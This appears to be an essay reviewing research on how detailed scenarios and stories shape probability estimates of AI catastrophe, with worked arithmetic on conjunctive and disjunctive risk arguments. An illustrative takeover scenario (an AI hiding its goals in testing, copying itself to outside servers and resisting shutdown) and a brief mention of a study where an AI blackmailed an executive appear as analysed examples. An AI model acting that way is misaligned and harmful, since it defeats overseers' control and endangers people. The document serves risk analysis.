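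In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky proposed an explanation called the simulation heuristic, in which people judge an outcome likely if they can easily imagine events leading to it. If this is right, trying to imagine an outcome should make it seem less likely when it is hard to imagine, and Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that it can. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought themselves more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought themselves less likely to catch it than students who had only read about those symptoms.

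Imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Ariel Levi and John Pryor (1987) studied predictions about a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. People's predictions changed when they thought of reasons why one candidate would win, but changed little when they pictured him winning. This fits the heart-attack result, in which the causal link mattered more than the extra detail.

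These findings suggest that a scenario about AI will raise a reader's estimate most if it gives a chain of reasons that is easy to follow. A dangerous system with a human motive should seem more likely than one with aims that readers can't picture, even if engineers are more likely to build the second. But none of these experiments involved AI, and most measured people's opinions soon after a short exercise, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain a month after reading a long scenario.

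### Listing the ways something could happen

Reports on AI risk often list several routes to a catastrophe. Such a list can raise readers' estimates of the catastrophe's probability even if none of the routes is told as a story.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained this with support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, then:

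judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of an event tends to increase its support, because people think of cases they had overlooked or give more weight to the cases named. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The table gives the average answers.

| Broad description | Judged probability | Probabilities of the named parts | Sum of the parts |
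|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11% | 53% |
| Total | 90% | | 126% |

Every death has either a natural or an unnatural cause, so both totals should be 100%. Students gave accidents alone the same probability as all unnatural causes. Longer lists can produce much higher totals. When Craig Fox asked basketball fans how likely each of the eight remaining teams was to win a championship, the probabilities added up to about 240%.

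Suppose a reader gives a support of 2 to "an AI catastrophe" and 8 to "no catastrophe" (the numbers are invented). The judged probability of catastrophe is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If a report names three routes to catastrophe, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the total support for catastrophe rises to 3.5 and the judged probability to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%. If the report also described ways people could avoid a catastrophe, and this raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 8 to 14, the judged probability would return to 3.5 ÷ 17.5, or 20%. The reader's answer therefore depends partly on which side the report describes in more detail.

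A longer description can also give the better estimate. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a last category for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram gave this category a probability of about 8%. Other people saw a diagram with several major causes removed. They should have raised the category to about 47%, but they gave it only 14% because they overlooked real causes that weren't listed. If readers have overlooked real routes to an AI catastrophe, a list of those routes could correct their estimates in the same way.

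Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual examples could lower people's probability estimate for the whole category. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. These examples presumably drew attention away from cancer and heart disease. A scenario that focuses on a strange mechanism, such as robots the size of insects, might therefore make a catastrophe seem less likely.

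### Vivid wording

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982) reviewed experiments that compared vivid and dull presentations of the same information, and most found no difference in people's judgments. This was true of colorful language and of added pictures. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that a scenario sways readers because its named characters and sharp images make it more memorable than a table.

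The main exception was that one person's case often influenced people more than statistics did. But a case history and statistics contain different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vividness. People may simply make poor use of statistics. Taylor and Thompson also noted that participants in a laboratory have to pay attention to whatever the researchers give them. Vivid material might matter more outside the laboratory, where it competes with other things for attention.

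Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993) found that vivid phrases could make a message less persuasive when people weren't concentrating on it, apparently because the phrases distracted them from the argument.

Rewriting *AI 2027* in duller prose, with the same chain of causes, might therefore do little to change how probable its events seem. A whole narrative could still affect readers by absorbing them in the story, which psychologists call transportation and study with different experiments.

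### Tetlock's experts and the futures of Canada

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing longer scenarios on political experts. He used the kind of scenario exercise that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Participants imagine a wider range of futures than usual and work out a full story for each, including the forces that could bring it about. Tetlock's experts considered the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, and gave probabilities for the possible outcomes before and after the exercise.

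According to Econlib, an economics website, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before they worked through the scenarios. Afterward, the average total for Canada was 158%. The scenarios were increasingly specific stories in which, for example, Quebec seceded and Alberta considered joining the United States. Each story seemed plausible while the experts were thinking about it, and they found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

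The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The Istanbul experiment left open whether the lower or higher estimates were more accurate, and here the lower ones were. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because the exercise would have looked like a success if Canada had broken up. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited.

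Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were the better forecasters in his other tests, but the scenarios affected them more than they affected hedgehogs, apparently because hedgehogs readily dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory. The effect increased with added detail, and it was larger for experts on the topic than for educated outsiders and larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

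Of these studies, Tetlock's comes closest to the situation of an AI researcher reading a long scenario. It suggests that open-mindedness and knowledge of the field may make such a reader more likely to overrate the scenario, since someone who knows the subject can fill in the missing steps. Tetlock's experts, however, considered several competing futures and assigned a probability to each. A reader of *AI 2027* follows a single course of events that splits into two endings, and may never estimate the probability of any alternative. Such a reader could overrate the scenario and have no total above 100% to reveal the error.

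Even people who notice that their probabilities add up to more than 100% have to decide how to correct them. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 60% probability that a country stays as it is, 25% that one region secedes and 15% that the whole country breaks up. After the exercise, the expert's probabilities are 60%, 55% and 43%, a total of 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 38%, 35% and 27%, which add up to 100%. But the combined probability of secession or breakup has risen from 40% to 62%, although the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

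When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, foxes tended to make this kind of correction and keep much of the scenarios' influence, while hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers. Going back is right if the exercise only made some outcomes easier to imagine, but part of the increase is justified if it uncovered a route the expert had overlooked. Researchers who later trained people for a forecasting tournament tried to keep this benefit. They taught forecasters to think of more possible futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to make sure their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%.

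## Multiplying the steps of an AI takeover story

A reader who suspects that a takeover scenario has become too convincing can split it into steps, estimate the chance of each one and multiply. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen before AI systems take control, and the reader gives each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

Every step looked likely, but the story as a whole probably won't happen. There may be other ways to reach the same ending, though. With five separate routes, each with this 10.7% chance and independent of the rest, the chance that at least one occurs is:

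1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵ ≈ 0.43, or about 43%

Both figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all a reader knows is that each of the ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero, if at least one always fails, to 80%, if they always occur together. The chance that at least one of the five routes occurs could be as low as 11%, if they always occur together, or as high as 54%, if no two can occur together.

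The steps of a takeover story are likely to share causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each step has a 95% chance of happening in the careless world and a 65% chance in the careful one, so the average is still 80%. Suppose also that the steps and routes are independent within each world.

| Assumption | All ten steps of one route | At least one of five such routes |
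|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 11% | 43% |
| The world is careless or careful | 31% | 53% |

The shared cause nearly triples the chance that a given route succeeds, but it also makes the routes tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the five routes as independent, each with a 31% chance, would give an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, which is far too high.

The safe way to multiply is to estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened:

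P(all ten) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, if step 1) × … × P(step 10, if steps 1 to 9)

This formula is correct whether or not the steps are independent. In the example, the second step has an 83% chance of happening if the first has happened, and the tenth has a 94% chance if the first nine have. The chance rises because each completed step is evidence that the world is careless.

### The case against detailed scenarios

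In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky advises readers to feel every added detail as a burden. He suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If one claim has 1 bit of improbability and an independent claim has 4, together they have 5, or a probability of 1 in 32. People tend to average the improbabilities instead of adding them, so a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

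Yudkowsky also warns that support for one part of a story doesn't extend to the rest. One of his acquaintances was impressed by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason than for that particular one. When someone describes a future nanotechnology war that starts because China rejects an arms control agreement, he asks how they know it will be China.

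Marcus makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027*. He compares its appeal to that of the Linda problem and objects that it gives no probabilities for other scenarios. He calls the story a "house of improbable longshots", which include reliable AI agents, a new kind of AI memory, particular political choices and machines with particular motives. For illustration, he supposes eight such conditions, each independent and with a 5% chance of coming true. The probability that all eight come true is then 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

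The request for alternatives is reasonable, but the calculation is much weaker. Marcus chose the 5% figures without estimating any of the steps, and he assumed independence for simplicity. Progress that produced reliable AI agents would presumably make several of the later technical steps more likely. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 1 in 700, which is 36 million times higher than his result. Marcus also notes that if one longshot arrives late, everything after it is delayed. That objection applies to the scenario's dates, and the same events could still happen a few years later.

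### An improbable plot and a probable ending

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gives the usual defense of detailed scenarios, which is that writers mostly mean that something similar will happen and add specifics because many people struggle with purely abstract claims. The commenter admits that some readers will mistake the details for the claim.

The defense works only if the author can say what "something like this" covers. One way to find out is to look for the details whose removal would change the conclusion. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI keeps bioengineered humanlike creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything. Marcus includes them in the outcome whose chance he calls "indistinguishable from zero", and he may well be right about that outcome. But if the creatures are removed from the story, the AI has still killed almost everyone, so their improbability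 is not evidence about the danger. Removing the assumption that the AI is misaligned would change the conclusion, because this story has no takeover without it.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, went further in 2022. He argued that survival is a small target, in reply to people who kept telling him that he seemed to see catastrophe as one. In his rough model, researchers must solve the technical problem of making AI safe, a leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Failure at any of these could be enough for disaster, and he put the chance of disaster at over 90%.

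Soares accepted that his conditions are correlated, since a world able to meet one of them is more likely to meet the others. He concluded that adding conditions can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The 90% therefore rests mainly on his low opinion of human institutions, which he supports by citing the American response to COVID-19, and much less on the number of conditions. The same correction for correlation applies to Marcus's eight longshots.

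*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that counting many routes to disaster can also mislead, by pushing an estimate too high. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 10%. A cautious person who hesitates to go below 5% for any route, and so assigns 5% to each, will get about 40%.

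### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to describe three mistakes that make such products too low. People don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a skeptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages. He thought the third mistake was especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because a 90%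 estimate for one stage will sound reckless to them.

The Trump example is less damning than it first appears. Replacing Silver's 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74%, and leaving the other four at 50%, roughly triples the original forecast, from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is still low. Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. The market price shows that Silver's last two figures were poor by March, but not what the right forecast was in August.

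Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another participant pointed out that conditioning is hard in practice. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of revival. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and each would need this kind of adjustment.

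Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so "fallacy" is too strong a name for the method. The term describes a habit of estimating those probabilities badly.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument has no plot, and each premise covers many possible stories.

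| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
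| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith anticipated much of Yudkowsky's criticism. He called his result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and he thought adding a percentage point or two would cover the cases he had missed. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he had deliberately kept the versions consistent. He added that compressing an argument is also risky, because one broad premise can contain several conditions that are easy to miss.

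In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, but small increases would be enough to explain it. Raising the first five by five or ten points each, to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45%, brings the product to almost 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the premises is therefore more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it, since two people who get 1% and 40% can at least find out which premises they disagree on.

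Lifland thought the structure of the argument might bias people toward low probability estimates. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he objected that the argument treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that has avoided disaster up to 2070 may still be in danger in 2071. He compared this objection to Soares's complaint.

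More recently, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6% in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 90% chance that people build AI able to seize power, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after near misses, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity.

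Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already said that his estimate for each stage assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms doubted that he had adjusted his numbers enough. The two 30% figures support Harms, because if ordinary training fails, that suggests the problem is hard, and better methods should be more likely to fail too. Raising the second figure to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%.

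Harms also listed routes that the product leaves out, such as people using obedient AI to build a weapon, or a gradual loss of influence with no attack. The blogger had covered the first separately, in an estimate of about 8% for other ways that AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment. By his estimates, those other ways were about three times as probable as the route he had analyzed in five steps.

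### Starting from survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals keep it from destroying people, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is again a product, with each failure estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed.

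They argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. To get the risk below 1%, someone who rated all four equally would have to give each a 68% chance of working after any earlier ones had failed. That may sound reasonable for a single safeguard, but it is harder to defend for the fourth, because by then scientists have built the AI, governments have failed to ban it and its goals are dangerous. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that the relations between the safeguards make disaster more probable than it first appears.

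*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) points out that the two methods err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's method misses some routes to disaster, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. Starting from survival misses some ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems restraining hostile ones, so it gives an upper bound. Dung recommends using both. The bounds hold only if the probabilities being multiplied are right, which nobody can check directly.

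Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point in principle but doubted that their list left out much. They compared it to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, where an unlisted reason is unlikely. The comparison seems too reassuring, because people have seen many friends skip parties and learned why, but nobody has seen a civilization survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

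### Working through a scenario

These arguments suggest a way to read a takeover scenario, illustrated below with invented numbers. In the story, one company's research AI hides its real goals during testing in spring 2031, copies itself to outside servers, takes over automated factories and defeats every attempt to shut it down.

The reader should first name the general claim, for example that AI systems permanently take control from people by 2045. The next step is to mark the load-bearing details by removing each one and checking whether the claim still follows. The company, the season and the factories can go, although the AI needs some source of power. Four conditions remain, and the reader estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

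- Developers build AI capable of taking over: 60%.
- It has unintended goals and passes the tests anyway: 25%.
- It escapes its developers' control: 50%.
- People fail to stop it: 30%.

The product is 2.25%. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends this kind of calculation and tells assessors to consider how many opportunities each step has. A story usually follows one AI system making one escape. If developers run thousands of similar systems, the 50% has to cover all of their attempts.

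Each step also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that support for one link in a chain doesn't automatically support the whole chain, and that blocking one route may leave others open. A laboratory test in which a model hides its goals provides evidence about the second condition but little about the fourth.

Other routes come last. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how to add them without counting anything twice: its formula gives two routes the same opening steps, and counts the second only where the first has not occurred. Here, the second route might be that people gradually hand decisions to capable AI until they can't take them back. Suppose this has a 6% chance if developers build such AI and the first route doesn't happen. The first route has a 3.75% chance once the AI exists, so the total is:

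0.60 × (0.0375 + 0.9625 × 0.06) ≈ 5.7%

The original plot is far less likely than this. If the details the reader set aside have chances of 20% (the company), 5% (the season) and 30% (the factories), given everything else in the story, the plot exactly as written has a probability of about 1 in 15,000. A critic who calls the story absurdly improbable and a defender who gives the general claim a chance of about 6% can therefore both be right.

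The reader can then estimate the risk a second way, by listing the ways people could keep control and judging the chance that all of them fail. If this gives 20% and the first calculation gave 6%, the gap is a reason to look for routes to disaster that the first calculation left out and ways to keep control that the second left out.

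## Experiments on what readers come to believe from stories

Few people who read a takeover scenario will do this kind of arithmetic afterward, and most will keep whatever impression the story left. Psychologists have studied since the early 1990s how much stories affect people's beliefs about the real world. Most of their experiments used short stories about students or crimes, and the few about AI mostly used articles or headlines.

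### Facts and falsehoods picked up from fiction

Many of the experiments use a short story called "The Kidnapping", in which a radical group seems to take a student named Brad prisoner, but his parents and friends have staged everything. The characters also chat about unrelated topics and make some false claims, for example that mental illness is contagious. Participants later rate how much they agree with such statements.

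Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis used this method in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997). Students read a story set either at their own university or at another one, and only the story set elsewhere significantly changed their beliefs. The researchers concluded that readers must make an effort to disbelieve fiction. Presumably they are more likely to make that effort when they know the setting. If so, stories about AI should be especially persuasive, because readers have no experience of a world with superintelligent machines.

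Other researchers then ran three exact replications. Readers again accepted more of the false claims, so the basic effect seems reliable. But the setting made no difference this time, which casts doubt on the idea that unfamiliar settings make stories more persuasive.

Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) tested whether people use fiction to answer factual questions. Their participants read stories that contained correct facts, wrong ones or neither, and then took a general knowledge test. Correct facts in the stories led to more right answers, and wrong ones led to more wrong answers. In later experiments by Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006), a general warning that the stories might contain errors did little to stop readers from relying on them. This suggests that the wary reader of historical novels whom Friend described may still pick up errors. A novel about AI could be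 right about how computer chips are made and wrong about how developers train a model, and a reader might retain both equally well.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, asked whether such beliefs fade. They gave 58 people in Cologne a German version of "The Kidnapping" with eight true and eight false claims, and gave 23 others an unrelated story. Half the participants rated the claims the same day and half two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, people who had read false claims endorsed the corresponding truths 0.34 points less than the control group on the same day, and 0.61 points less after two weeks. Appel and Richter propose that readers at first discount a claim because it came from a story, then stop discounting it because they forget the source sooner than the claim.

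The evidence for growth is weaker than the title suggests. The significant result is for the gap between true and false claims, and part of that gap opened because agreement with the true claims rose slightly. For the false claims alone, the increase was 0.27 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.18 points based on the two groups' standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The groups were also made up of different people, about 29 in each.

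Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker (2020) pooled studies that took measurements after a delay and found that stories still had an effect. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing research on absorption in stories, write that people are changed "at least temporarily". It seems safe to say that beliefs taken from a story can last for two weeks, but not that they usually get stronger.

### Absorption in a story

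In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) measured transportation, or absorption in a story, with 15 questions, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. They expected absorbed readers to argue less with the story and to experience it more like a real event.

Three of their four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Participants estimated how often stabbing deaths happen in the United States and at an Ohio mall, choosing from eight frequencies for each. Their study is therefore one of the few on stories to measure something close to a probability.

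Green and Brock split the readers at the median transportation score. In all three experiments, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more frequent, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, although the difference in the smallest experiment could have been due to chance. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations means that the average absorbed reader gave a higher frequency than about two thirds of the less absorbed readers.

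A single murder is almost no evidence of how often such murders happen. But these results are correlations, and people who already think violence is common may be more easily absorbed in a story about it. In a follow-up with 50 students, Green and Brock measured beliefs several weeks before the reading. Earlier beliefs didn't predict absorption, but absorption predicted changes in views about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. Green and Brock did not report such a change in estimates of violence.

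Absorption was hard to control. Telling students to read like an actor preparing a role, or to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, had little effect, and some of those looking for words admitted that they had got caught up in the story. The fourth experiment, with 258 students, used a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. This time, looking for difficult words reduced absorption, and it also lowered agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. This is the best evidence in the study that absorption causes a change of mind, but it concerns readers' values rather than how likely they think an event is.

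In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to go back and circle anything in "Murder at the Mall" that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the other half between 10 and 11. An absorbed reader of an AI takeover scenario might similarly miss a step that doesn't work. Readers may also have been less absorbed because they noticed more passages that rang false.

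The experiments also varied the label, so that some students believed they were reading a newspaper report, others a short story, and in one experiment others a doctor's dream. The label made no difference to how absorbed they were and no consistent difference to their beliefs. This might be because many readers of the murder story couldn't recall the label afterward. But in the fourth experiment nearly everyone recalled it, and fiction still influenced beliefs as much as fact did. The argument over whether *AI 2027* is a forecast or science fiction matters for judging the text, but it may matter much less for its effect on readers.

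### How large the average effect is

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined dozens of experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. The correlation between receiving the story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, from 37 studies with 7,376 participants, and 0.19 for attitudes, from 40 studies with 7,132. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, which means the average reader agrees with the story more than about 64% of non-readers do. The evidence was mixed on whether fictional stories persuade people less than factual ones.

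Absorption is more strongly associated with beliefs and attitudes, at about 0.32 in a meta-analysis by Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga (2013). That figure includes people who were absorbed because they already liked the message, so it probably overstates the effect of absorption.

Comparing a story with no message doesn't show whether it persuades better than an argument. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments that compared individual stories with statistics in health messages. They found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) likewise found that statistics were usually more persuasive, except on emotionally engaging subjects such as severe threats, where individual cases were. These results may not carry over to scenarios about AI. Extinction is a severe threat, but the studies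 mostly concerned dangers such as disease, which have real cases and statistics, whereas the alternatives to an AI scenario are arguments and expert forecasts.

### Films, headlines and articles about AI

"Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No" (Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, 2018) reports an early test of whether fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In the survey, Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have caused the opposition, but people who dislike the idea of killer robots may also choose or remember films about them, and age or politics could affect both. In the experimental part, Young and Carpenter reminded some people of science fiction before asking about the weapons. They didn't show anyone a film, so they couldn't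 measure the effect of watching one.

The same problem affects any survey that links film viewing to fear of AI. Communication researchers have long found that people who watch a lot of violent television are more afraid of crime, but after decades of such surveys it is still debatable whether the viewing causes the fear or the fear leads people to watch.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This counts against one form of Ball's complaint about who sets the terms of debate, at least for ordinary readers over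 a few minutes. The experiments don't show how legislators or journalists divide their time, and they used headlines, which lack the plot and characters that can absorb readers of a story.

Longer texts can also change opinions within one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans without a background in computer science read excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a report on why the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and a description of an experiment in which an AI model blackmailed an executive. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing.

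Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures are less decisive than they look because the analysis compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so it can't separate the effect of the articles from a wish to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. For safety testing, the questions asked before and after reading also differed, and everyone got them in the same order.

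The result on losing control of AI, the one closest to a takeover scenario, was inconclusive. The questions also measured agreement with statements, such as that humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". A person could agree with that whether they thought the chance was 5% or 60%.

The main part of the experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems that described the software either as something that thinks and decides or as a tool with mechanisms. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the pooled evidence favored no difference between the two descriptions, and for the other it was inconclusive. This fits Taylor and Thompson's finding that vivid wording seldom changes judgments. For anyone worried about the influence of AI stories, the events in them are probably a better place to start than the wording.

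AI experts might react differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned experts to read one of four texts. The first was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The second was a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The third was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

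Assigning scenarios to experts at random is the right approach, but this design can't isolate the effect of storytelling because the texts also differ in author, argument and subject. The survey had 111 participants, or about 28 for each text, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, which is twice the average effect Braddock and Dillard found for stories.

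### The As-If Machine

Readers of *AI 2027* follow events that happen to other people, whereas Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested what happens when people write the story about themselves. Their system asks a person about their life and uses a language model to write the opening of a story in which some event disrupts that life. The person then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the model suggests the next few words.

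The first experiment had 1,007 American participants and was about science funding. In the story, the participant has to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government has cut training grants. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

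Participants rated how close the risk felt, for example how clearly they could imagine its effects on their own lives, and answered questions about policy. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitude | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
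| Own story against expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Own story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert-written story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Writing their own story made people see both risks as much closer. It changed their attitudes to satellite security considerably, but their attitudes to science funding only slightly, by 0.10, which could be due to chance.

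The study in the last row is the most like reading a published scenario. Its expert-written stories made the issues feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but hardly changed attitudes. The science story is a poor comparison because it described a girl whom a new treatment cured of cancer, rather than the harm from a cut. The satellite story is a fairer comparison because it came from a NATO workshop and described daily life after an attack. Lifland wanted *AI 2027* to make the issue feel more pressing or real, and these results suggest that a written scenario can do that, but they give less reason to expect that readers will change their minds about policy.

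Making a risk feel personal also seems to have mattered more than absorption. When Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the two experiments, the system increased absorption only to the extent that it made the risk feel closer. Closeness also accounted for most of the link to attitudes, but the researchers didn't vary closeness at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

They suspect that attitudes changed less in the first experiment because people had already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In both experiments, people who knew less about the subject tended to show a larger gain in closeness. Neither subject was AI risk. Since the public dispute of autumn 2026, AI may be more like science funding than satellite security,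 in which case stories would have small effects on attitudes, but this is a guess.

Participants' comments show that the details a writer adds to make a scenario feel real can also give readers more to disbelieve or distract them from its subject. The 14-month wait helped some people imagine the problem, but others rejected it as too long. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, which came up in 29 of 78 critical comments. One person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so interested in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

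### When a change of mind is a mistake

Closeness, attitude and probability can change separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a satellite attack has a 2% chance this year and would cost them $500 in lost work, for an expected loss of $10. While writing a story about the attack, they realize that card payments, navigation and phones would fail too, and they raise their estimate of the cost to $2,000. Their expected loss is now $40, so they have good reason to support more spending on protection, even though they still think the chance is 2%.

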